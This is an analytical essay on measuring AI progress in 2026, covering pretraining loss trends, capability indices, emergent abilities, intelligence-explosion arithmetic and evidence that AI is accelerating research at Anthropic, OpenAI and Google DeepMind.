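$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is $e^L$, so the loss is also the log-perplexity. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

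OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results, meeting in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that month and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity improved by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it. The ratio between the two rates of loss reduction could be anywhere from four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

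By November the new trend line for loss was about 0.10 below the old one, a gap equal to four and a half years of progress at the earlier rate. For comparison, eighteen months after the first reasoning models appeared, ECI was about two years ahead of its old trend because of its steeper slope, not counting the initial jump. The change in loss built up over several models, so it is a trend break rather than a discontinuity. A forecast that extrapolated the loss in January 2026 would still have been badly wrong by the end of the year.

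The old rate was unusually slow, though. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Improvement resumed with GPT-5.3, and the internal model OpenAI was testing in November was better still. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took the figures as evidence that pretraining still has room to improve. That seems right for 2026, but "plateau" would have been a fair description of OpenAI's main models from 2023 to 2025.

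### Why OpenAI's loss fell faster

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements and its hardware supply kept growing. OpenAI's Greg Brockman described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. Once OpenAI had fixed pretraining, it could use the accumulated ideas and then the spare hardware in a few large training runs. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would have left time for those runs. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks any other explanation should have to be better.

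AI itself may have contributed to the change. By 2026 it was writing much of the code at the leading companies, and Pachocki expects it to contribute to a similar burst of better training algorithms as early as 2027 (Lorica 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). AI's help fits the timing of the change, but it less easily explains the size. METR's assessment of Anthropic, which Newsroom America mentions, suggested that AI might be doubling the speed of progress there. If the effect at OpenAI was similar, most of a sevenfold change would have to come from other causes.

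The choice of test data could also have exaggerated the break. The sample is small and consists of OpenAI's own code, so training on more code of that kind would lower this loss faster than the loss on ordinary prose. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it. He also says the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens, which came between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict one at a time, so an uncorrected change would have hidden some of the progress in 2024. If the true early rate was 0.044 a year instead of 0.022, the later rate was only 3.5 times as fast. But a change in tokenization in 2024 couldn't by itself have made the loss start falling quickly in 2026.

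Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to METR's reading of the curve, as reported by Techkoll, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than at OpenAI, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies used different test data, so their loss levels are not directly comparable.

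This is roughly what one would expect if much of OpenAI's break came from catching up, because Anthropic hadn't stalled and so had less to catch up on. Catching up doesn't explain why Anthropic sped up at all, but AI help might, as might new hardware that reached both companies in the same year. The next few OpenAI models should help to separate the explanations. If OpenAI has been working through a backlog, the fall should slow once the backlog runs out. If AI help is the main cause, the faster rate should last or increase, and should appear at other companies too.

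### Why ECI did not break in 2026

Neither ECI nor the METR Capability Index, METR's own combined measure, has a matching break in early 2026. This is odd if loss is the more basic measure of intelligence.

Reinforcement learning explains much of why capability scores can rise while loss barely changes. Loss describes a model at the end of pretraining, before reinforcement learning begins. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that large-scale reinforcement learning produced big gains on ECI and other measures with almost no change in loss. Lorica gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, an early reasoning model, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, respectively.

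That explains how ECI could rise while loss stayed flat, but not why ECI didn't rise faster when loss began to fall quickly. On 5 December three METR researchers suggested a reason, which Techkoll describes. Models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as the long chains of reasoning they write before answering. ECI and METR's index let models produce as much output as helps them, so scores depend on both good prediction and good use of output. OpenAI's models have differed in the balance between the two.

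Suppose an index gained 14 points in 2025, with 12 from better use of output and 2 from better prediction. If it gained another 14 in 2026, but with 5 from better use of output and 9 from better prediction, its growth would look steady even though the contribution from each source had changed sharply. METR raises this possibility in an unfinished research note. The two changes would have to nearly cancel out, which could happen by coincidence or because a company has a limited number of researchers and chips and puts more of them into whichever method is currently producing more improvement.

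An overall curve can therefore be smooth even if no single method improves smoothly. The forecast then depends on new methods continuing to arrive. Between 2023 and 2025, OpenAI's pretraining stalled and reasoning models took over as the source of progress. The ECI curve does not guarantee that another method will be ready the next time one stalls.

### How much depends on the scale

The smoothness of these curves may come partly from their scales, since equal steps on an index may not represent equal gains in ability. ECI's units come from a statistical model, as IQ points do. The agreement between ECI and time horizons on what happened in 2024 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because both rely on benchmarks that people design around what current models can almost do, and so both could share the same distortion.

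This objection works well against claims about gradual curvature, and much less well against a sharp break. Suppose $y$ is the measure and $z = f(y)$ is the same measure on a different smooth scale. Then

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = f'(y)\,\frac{dy}{dt}$$

$y$ has the same value just before and just after a break, so $f'(y)$ is the same too. If $y$ suddenly becomes seven times as steep, so does $z$. Stretching the axis can turn a gentle curve into a straight line but can't remove a corner. If OpenAI's loss really has a corner at that date and ECI doesn't, then loss and ECI can't be two scales for the same thing.

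An uneven scale can still create a false break in a trend, and METR's scale may be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without METR's assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that took humans longer were hardly any harder for AI. Outside that range, METR's assumption was close to correct. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

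The best models crossed the easy range, where minutes were easier to gain, around the time of the speed-up that researchers date to 2024. METR's revised figures give GPT-4 a horizon of about 3.5 minutes in 2023, GPT-4o about 6 minutes in 2024, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 an hour in early 2025. The easy range may therefore account for some of the speed-up, but it can't account for all of it. Entirely above that range, the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 that November, doubling every 3.7 months.

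### Horizons in real work

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, criticizes time horizons on more practical grounds. He compares data OpenAI and Google have published on the tasks AI completes inside their own companies with the horizons predicted from the same models' ECI scores. At 80% reliability, the predicted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The original AI 2027 scenario overestimated both companies' figures by a factor of more than 110.

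A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if horizons in real work also doubled every 3.6 months, they would be about a year and a half behind the predictions. That lag would matter a great deal to someone planning for next year, but it wouldn't change the shape of the curve. Naam also finds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations did. If this continues, horizons in real work are on a flatter curve, and no fixed correction to the predictions will match them.

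Four months is a short time to base that conclusion on. Naam also compares real work with extrapolated horizons rather than with METR's direct measurements, so errors in the extrapolation may explain some of the gap. But METR's own account of its tests would lead one to expect a large gap. The tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, while most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. METR found that models did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when it was scored by automatic tests.

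### Which descriptions the data exclude

A constant rate of progress since 2023 fits WeirdML V2 but not ECI, time horizons or the mathematics index. The idea that AI progress has stalled fits even worse. OpenAI's pretraining did nearly stall for almost three years, but the company's models improved faster than before during that time by other means.

ECI has also shown no jump comparable to the great discontinuities in other technologies. Ten years of progress at the rate before reasoning models would be 60 points, three times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The largest recent increase from one record score to the next was under 3 points. A forecaster who drew a straight line through ECI scores and redrew it whenever the slope changed would have done fairly well, but would have needed luck to predict when those changes would come.

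The data don't yet show whether progress has followed a series of straight stretches, each steeper than the last, or a curve that steepens continuously. If the curve bends strongly, the difference will be visible fairly soon. For example, if the slope in 2026 is 14 ECI points a year, a hyperbola that approaches infinity in 2030 would be four times as steep by 2028, at about 56 points a year, while a straight stretch would still add 14. For work that depends on judgment, METR's new tests have only just begun to produce the data needed to fit a trend.

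## Sudden gains on single tasks

ECI and time horizons are averages over many tasks, and an average can rise steadily even if models go from failing to succeeding at each task almost instantly. Suppose a test covers 1,000 skills and models acquire about 20 of them a month, each one overnight. The average then rises steadily by two percentage points a month, but someone who needs one particular skill gets no use from AI until models acquire it.

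The software developer Simon Willison (2026) thought something like this had happened in coding. In January he wrote that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were an incremental improvement that had crossed "an invisible capability line", suddenly opening up many much harder problems. No new ECI record that winter beat the previous one by more than 2.8 points.

### Fifty steps in a row

Many tasks have a lot of steps and fail if any one of them fails. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, and the steps are independent, it completes all $n$ of them with probability $p^n$:

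| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | practically 0 |
| 95% | 60% | 8% | practically 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 61% |

Raising the success rate on each step from 95% to 99% makes success on the 50-step task likely instead of rare. Attempts at the 500-step task still almost always fail.

The jump in success on a task with many steps is less abrupt than it looks, though. If errors are rare, the chance of completing all $n$ steps is about $e^{-n\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error rate per step. This chance is 10% when $n\varepsilon$ is about 2.3 and 90% when $n\varepsilon$ is about 0.105, so the error rate has to fall by a factor of about 22 in between, however many steps there are. Success on a longer task therefore comes later but rises no more suddenly. If the error rate halved every year, the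 climb from 10% to 90% would take about four and a half years, and if it halved every four months, the climb would take eighteen months.

A model's success rate could rise much faster if it learned to check its own work. Suppose it makes an error on 5% of steps, so it has an 8% chance of completing the 50-step task. If it starts to catch and repair nine out of ten errors, its chance rises to 78%. This is close to the missing part that Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind, because one modest addition makes the model's other abilities useful.

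### The dispute over emergent abilities

Jason Wei and colleagues made the pattern famous in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They plotted results from five families of models against training compute. On arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, the GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training reached about 2 × 10²² operations, then improved sharply. The scores of Google's LaMDA models rose at about 10²³. On MMLU, models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better.

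Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring caused most of these jumps. An addition problem usually earns a point only if every digit is right. If the answers have five digits, a model that gets each digit right half the time will score about 3%, and one that gets each digit right 90% of the time will score about 59%. When the researchers gave GPT-3 models partial credit for nearly correct answers, the improvement was smooth. Larger test sets also showed that some smaller models had been doing better than chance. A model that is right once in a thousand attempts has about a 90% chance of scoring zero on a 100-question test.

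"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examined BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, and found that more than 92% of the apparent emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. One required an exact match, and the other marked multiple-choice answers right or wrong. The researchers also made "emergent" abilities appear in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

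One objection is that the smooth measures may be the misleading ones. In a comment on *are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage*, a LessWrong page about the paper, one reader argues that perplexity matters only to information theorists, and that its curve is smooth because it averages hundreds or thousands of separate plateaus and breakthroughs, much like the test with 1,000 skills. The reader doesn't demonstrate this, but because such averaging is possible, a smooth loss curve isn't enough to tell whether the underlying abilities arrived smoothly.

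Zhengxiao Du and colleagues tested the scoring explanation directly in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They trained more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion adjustable numbers, on the same data, and compared them by pretraining loss instead of size. On MMLU, a set of school mathematics problems and two Chinese counterparts, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. They then climbed, and models of different sizes with the same loss did about equally well. The bend was still there when the researchers used scores that give partial credit, so harsh scoring can't have been the whole cause. (Their loss figures aren't comparable with OpenAI's, which come from different text.)

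### Predicting scores from training

Later work has explained part of the unpredictability. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. They traced how each question's score is calculated, starting from the probability a model gave the right answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions unrelated to the ARC-AGI tests, the log-probability of the right answer rose closely with training compute for about 90% of the questions. When they compared that probability with those of the wrong answers, the relationship was that close for only 40%. Marking each answer simply right or wrong weakened it further.

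Abilities are hard to predict because a model's score also depends on the probabilities it gives to wrong answers. A larger model might raise its probability for the right answer from 2% to 4%, but its probability for a plausible wrong one from 1% to 5%. It would then get the question wrong despite having learned something. Partial-credit scoring didn't fix this, which weakens the hope from 2023 that such scoring would make abilities predictable.

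Averages over a whole benchmark are much easier. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 training experiments at Apple and compared the models on twelve benchmarks. With the ratio of training text to model size held fixed, accuracy $Q$ followed a simple law in training compute $C$:

$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

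Under this law, accuracy rises to its square root each time compute grows enough to halve the left-hand side. A score of 1% would become 10%, then 32%, 56% and 75%. In the many-step example, if reliability on one step follows the law, so does success on all 50 steps, with $A$ fifty times as large.

The researchers fitted the law to smaller runs and used it to predict the accuracy of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Their predictions were off by two percentage points on average, and by 5.6 on school mathematics. This is good evidence that accuracy can be forecast once it has started to rise, but weaker evidence about when an ability first appears, because the researchers excluded runs that scored less than five points above chance from the fit.

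Performance on individual problems can be irregular even when average performance is predictable. Krajewski and colleagues note that OpenAI forecast GPT-4's average performance on a coding test from runs with a thousandth of the compute, though on some problems bigger models did worse before they did better. Reinforcement learning may be similarly regular on average. Microsoft AI (2026) designed the reinforcement learning for its MAI-Thinking-1 model to produce steady gains over thousands of steps, with each multiplication of the training by a fixed factor adding roughly the same amount to the score.

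### Whole tasks still succeed or fail

The scoring argument shows that ability can build up before anyone sees it, but exact match is still the score that matters for tasks where partial success is useless. A payment program that gets 49 of its 50 steps right may send the money to the wrong person, and a burglar who gets through four of five locked doors leaves with nothing.

The difference can be large in current software work. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (November 2026) described SWE-CoWork, a new benchmark on which the best coding agents passed nearly two thirds of the individual tests but completely solved only 8 of 101 tasks. Researchers tracking the individual tests would think the agents were most of the way to solving the tasks, while a customer would see them fail 92% of the time. The customer might then see fairly rapid improvement as the remaining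 errors disappeared.

How reliable a model has to be before it is useful also depends on the cost of failure. Someone who needs a finished product on the first attempt might want 95% success. An attacker who can try again cheaply needs far less. With a 0.5% chance per attempt, 500 independent attempts give

$$1 - 0.995^{500} \approx 92\%$$

A model could therefore be useless to a company for an ordinary 50-step job but already useful to an attacker. Repetition doesn't always help this much, since a model that lacks some essential idea may fail every time. But Krajewski and colleagues found that the gain from repeated attempts at coding problems was predictable, and that models with more training gained faster from extra attempts.

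### ARC-AGI-3 and open mathematical problems

The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made of interactive environments where an AI has to work out what to do, in March 2026. People could solve all of the environments, while the best models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup. It scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and ARC Prize verified the result.

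Both results came from the same model, so the difference of nearly 30 points came from the setup. OpenAI had already reported that two settings improved the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6. One kept the model's previous reasoning available to it, and the other condensed the record of what it had done so far. Some "sudden" gains may therefore come from surrounding software that lets a model use abilities it already has.

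Going from under 1% to 70% in eight months is fast, but a rough calculation suggests it isn't wildly out of line with other measures. If the test behaves like a many-step task and the error rate per step halves every 3.6 months, the recent doubling time of METR's time horizons, a score of 1% in March would become about 37% in November. By that estimate, GPT-6.2 was about five months ahead of the trend, or somewhat more if the starting score was well below 1%. Scores were also bound to start near zero because ARC Prize designed the test around things people could do and models couldn't.

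Mathematics changed just as quickly. On 20 May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a belief about a problem Paul Erdős posed in 1946, which asks how many pairs among $n$ points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. *An OpenAI Model Just Cracked an 80-Year-Old Math Problem* describes how the model used algebraic number theory to find better arrangements than the square grids mathematicians had relied on. Specialists knew that theory well but had never applied it to this problem. By late November, mathematicians at Anthropic working with Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026) reports that their proof is about 17 million lines long in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check.

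Open problems are especially likely to produce sudden news about AI. A proof with one false step is usually worthless, and a single success among thousands of attempts settles the question permanently. Many of the problems people have failed to solve may also be only slightly beyond human ability. If so, a steadily improving AI would start solving them at around the same time.

### Pachocki's loss window

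Pachocki connects these breakthroughs to pretraining loss, which fell unusually fast at OpenAI in 2026. KIberblick sets out the levels he gives, all measured on OpenAI's own code:

| Log-perplexity | Models | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 | Useful step-by-step reasoning, the starting point for reasoning models |
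| Below 0.8 | Recent models | Large gains in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | A newer model | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | None announced | Further transformative abilities, which he doesn't name |

He recalls that soon after OpenAI switched to a model near 0.76, solutions to long-open problems appeared one after another in a single thread on the company's internal chat. He doesn't know what will appear in the next window and suspects nobody may be testing for it.

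OpenAI could reach that window soon. 自由時報's *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026) reports that an unreleased model had a loss of 0.732 in November. If loss keeps falling by 0.156 a year, OpenAI will reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four, between February and March 2027. At the pre-2026 rate, this would take one and a half to two and a half years.

One reason to expect small reductions in loss to matter is that loss is an average per token, so the effect multiplies over a long answer. For a passage of 100 tokens, lowering the average loss from 0.76 to 0.69 multiplies the probability of the exact text by $e^{100 \times 0.07}$, or about 1,100. This is the many-step example again, with tokens as the steps. Du and colleagues also found a real bend in test scores at a particular loss. Kaplan, who has doubts about basing limits on loss, agrees that researchers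 can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

None of this shows that the range from 0.68 to 0.70 is special. The multiplication works equally well between 0.80 and 0.73, and Du and colleagues found their bend by looking at scores on existing tests. The range includes 0.693, where perplexity is exactly 2, but that number has no special meaning, because the loss per token would change if OpenAI divided the same code into longer tokens. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki's list was easy to draw up afterwards. If new abilities arrive all the time, some will have arrived near any level one picks.

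A model's loss also doesn't determine what it can do, because reinforcement learning adds ability that barely shows up in the loss. A model with a better loss can even be less capable. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) gives figures from Kaplan's reply to Pachocki in which GPT-4.5 had a clearly better loss than o3 (about 0.876 against 0.902) but scored lower on Anthropic's capability index (137 against 149).

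Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured this effect in 19 reasoning models whose developers had published the underlying numbers. A linear formula using only loss and release date explained about 90% of the variation in their ECI scores, so loss is clearly informative. But at a fixed loss, ECI still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the best open models were improving overall. If the leading companies' models behave similarly, the loss at which a given ability appears will rise as later training improves. Ivanov got similar results with code, web pages and other text, which makes it less likely that Pachocki's choice of code is the main problem.

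Pachocki himself points out that nobody knows how low the loss can go. Some of the loss comes from text that no model could predict, and only the rest can shrink. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 removes more than a third of the avoidable loss if the floor is 0.60, but only a sixth if the floor is 0.40. A window of fixed width on this scale could therefore represent a modest improvement or a large one.

Pachocki's number is still useful because he gave it before any announced model had reached it. But his claim doesn't name an ability that such a model could turn out to lack. OpenAI could make the claim testable by choosing tasks that its model at 0.732 almost always fails, predicting which of them a model at 0.69 will complete, and giving both models the same reinforcement learning before comparing them.

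## Whether AI that improves AI creates a threshold

Pachocki could only suspect that new abilities appear at a certain loss, but the critical value for Good's intelligence explosion, in which AI designs better AI, follows from simple arithmetic. It is harder to find out whether AI companies are above or below that value. In 2026 several companies, along with METR, tried to measure how much AI was speeding up their research.

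### Doublings that get shorter

Suppose AI's ability doubles in twelve months, and each later doubling takes a fraction $f$ of the time of the one before. If $f$ is above 1, progress slows down. If it is exactly 1, progress is exponential. If it is below 1, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, as in Roodman's model of the economy. When the first doubling takes $T$ months and $f$ isn't exactly 1,

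$$\text{time for } n \text{ doublings} = T\,\frac{1-f^n}{1-f}$$

and for $f$ below 1 the whole series takes $T/(1-f)$. The table gives the times in months:

| $f$ | Three doublings | Ten doublings | All doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 40 | 191 | never |
| 1 | 36 | 120 | never |
| 0.95 | 34 | 96 | 240 |
| 0.8 | 29 | 54 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 21 | 24 | 24 |

If the first doubling of AI ability takes 12 months and each later one takes 0.8 times as long as the one before, three doublings take about 29 months, instead of 36 at a constant pace. Infinitely many doublings would take 60 months. Ability can't actually become infinite, so the model would fail before month 60, but by month 54 ability could already have grown a thousandfold.

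Crossing the critical value changes little at first. After three doublings, an $f$ of 0.95 has saved less than two months out of 36, which nobody could detect in noisy benchmark scores. After ten doublings, it has saved two years out of ten. Epoch AI had a similar difficulty when it tried to tell a hyperbola from a broken line.

A faster pace also doesn't show that $f$ is below 1. If AI makes research twice as fast and then gives no further gain, the doubling time falls from twelve months to six and stays there. Progress is then exponential again, at a faster rate. The doubling time keeps shrinking only if AI keeps speeding up research.

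### What determines the critical value

At the research organisation Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson studied a pure form of this loop. They imagined that AI does all AI research while the supply of chips stays fixed, so only better software can improve AI. They call runaway progress under these conditions a "software intelligence explosion".

In a simple version of such a model, $f$ depends on two quantities. The first is how much more research gets done when AI's ability doubles. If research effort rises by a factor of $2^a$, then $a$ is 1 when effort also doubles and 0.5 when it rises by about 41%. The second, $r$, is the number of times ability doubles when researchers double the total effort they have ever put in. It is low if good ideas quickly become harder to find. Each new doubling then needs $2^{1/r}$ times as much work as the last, and the improved AI does that work $2^a$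 times as fast, so

$$f = 2^{\,1/r - a}$$

If $a$ is 1, the doublings shrink whenever $r$ is above 1.

In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden put $r$ between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. By the formula, each doubling takes 2.8 times as long as the last when $r$ is 0.4, 0.6 times as long when it is 3.6, and 0.89 times as long at the median, which is just past the critical value. They gave about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. In their model, returns fall as software approaches its limits, so ability never becomes infinite.

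Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* describes two obstacles that could prevent such an explosion. A fixed number of chips limits how many experiments AI researchers can run at once, and training each new generation of AI could take months.

The limit on experiments lowers $a$. If thinking and experiments matter equally, and only the thinking improves, $a$ is 0.5 and $r$ has to exceed 2. If $r$ is 1.2, Davidson's median, each doubling would then take 26% longer than the last. But as Eth and Davidson point out, better algorithms have historically reduced the compute that experiments need. The same chips could then run more experiments, and $a$ would rise again.

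Training time limits how short the doublings can get. Suppose each generation doubles ability and takes at least three months to train. With $f$ at 0.8, doubling time reaches that limit after seven doublings, about four years in. After that, ability doubles every three months, which is exponential growth at four times the original pace. Eth and Davidson think better algorithms could also shorten training runs, which would lower the limit.

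### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence on AI improving AI comes from inside Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small METR team spent eleven weeks there between August and October. The team examined benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing and staff surveys, and interviewed about fifteen employees. It did not test the unreleased models itself.

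Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times. The public part of their evidence is that AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

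*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for that figure, but the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic may also have had a slow stretch before late 2025, which would exaggerate the later gain. When METR included other companies' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR considered two explanations for the drop. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

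METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. At this stage, AI was mostly helping people. It could not yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of training, though staff described early signs that it was beginning to.

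Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors go faster. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, which readers would need to estimate $r$ and $a$. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but the public can't verify that. METR took no payment from Anthropic and controlled its own conclusions, so some trust seems reasonable. Still, the public evidence supports "somewhere between slightly faster and three times as fast" much better than it supports "twice as fast, mostly because of AI".

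### How much faster researchers work

If AI really has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much:

1. AI improves through both better software and more computing power. If each used to supply half the growth, and computing power grows no faster than before, software has to improve three times as fast for the total to double. If software used to supply two thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast.
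2. Better software takes labour and experiments. If these matter equally and researchers get no extra computing power, labour has to rise by the square of the gain in software. Cotra uses a range of two to three for that gain, so she needs four to nine times the labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so holding the pace at double takes more and more labour. Cotra's rough figure for late 2026 is ten times.

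In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff gave a similar estimate of their own speed-up, about twelve times on average. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. People are poor judges of their own speed-up, and a coder who feels twelve times faster may still have to wait hours for a training run. When Anthropic reported a fourfold gain from its Mythos model, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* took the figure to mean that AI was as useful as having every employee work four hours for each actual hour, meetings included, and considered that very unlikely.

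Cotra's calculation also gives some reason for less alarm, because ten times the labour produces only twice the progress, and a constant tenfold speed-up wouldn't keep progress at that pace for long. Each doubling would take less time than the last only if AI's help grew faster than the problems got harder.

METR has tried to measure the speed-up with experiments. In early 2025 it found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes problems with a larger trial that began that August. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who expected the largest gains were probably the most likely to refuse, which would bias the measured speed-up downwards. Some of the developers who did take part ran several AI agents at once,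 so nobody could tell how long a single task had taken them.

In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud gave every participant AI, randomly assigning each person either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active work to speed up a script for further training a model. The Fable 5 group reached the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, making it 1.8 times as fast.

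The pilot compared one AI with another, so the gain over working without AI could be larger. Random assignment makes it better evidence than a staff poll. But it had only one task, and the result was a script's running time, which a computer can check. Choosing what to research is harder to check this way, and models had done badly on METR's tests of judgment.

### What the companies report

Anthropic estimated in September that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate. The growth is striking, but the share of work Claude leads doesn't measure how much it speeds up research. If Claude did that 26% instantly and gave no help with the rest, the work would take 74% as long, making research 1.35 times as fast. Most of the gain needed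 to double the speed would have to come from help with the work that people still lead.

Counts of code are harder to interpret. Anthropic's engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before 2025, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) argued that under standard economic assumptions the figure still implies that coding agents more than doubled researchers' output, though others at METR dispute this. He assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. That may be generous, since maintainers in a test described in METR's *Notes* would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed automatic checks.

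In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed the above-trend score of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and investment. Yet in an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. Both accounts could be true, since AI can contribute a lot to a steady index if progress would otherwise have slowed, and the later statement may refer to newer models.

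OpenAI's figures from November point to a possible bottleneck. Grendel1209 (2026) notes in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that researchers' use of AI had grown about tenfold since July and code per contributor had also risen steeply, but experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off. Grendel1209 takes this as evidence against METR's conclusion, reasoning that AI should help OpenAI about as much as Anthropic. A fixed supply of chips would produce the same pattern. Researchers may also have been running better experiments rather than more of them, which the count would not show.

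Cost could become a limit as well. dprkay estimates from OpenAI's charts that the tenth of its researchers who use AI most were each spending at least $7,500 a day on it by mid-August, double the figure five weeks earlier. Even if the true cost to OpenAI is a tenth of that, dprkay thinks the company can afford only a few more doublings.

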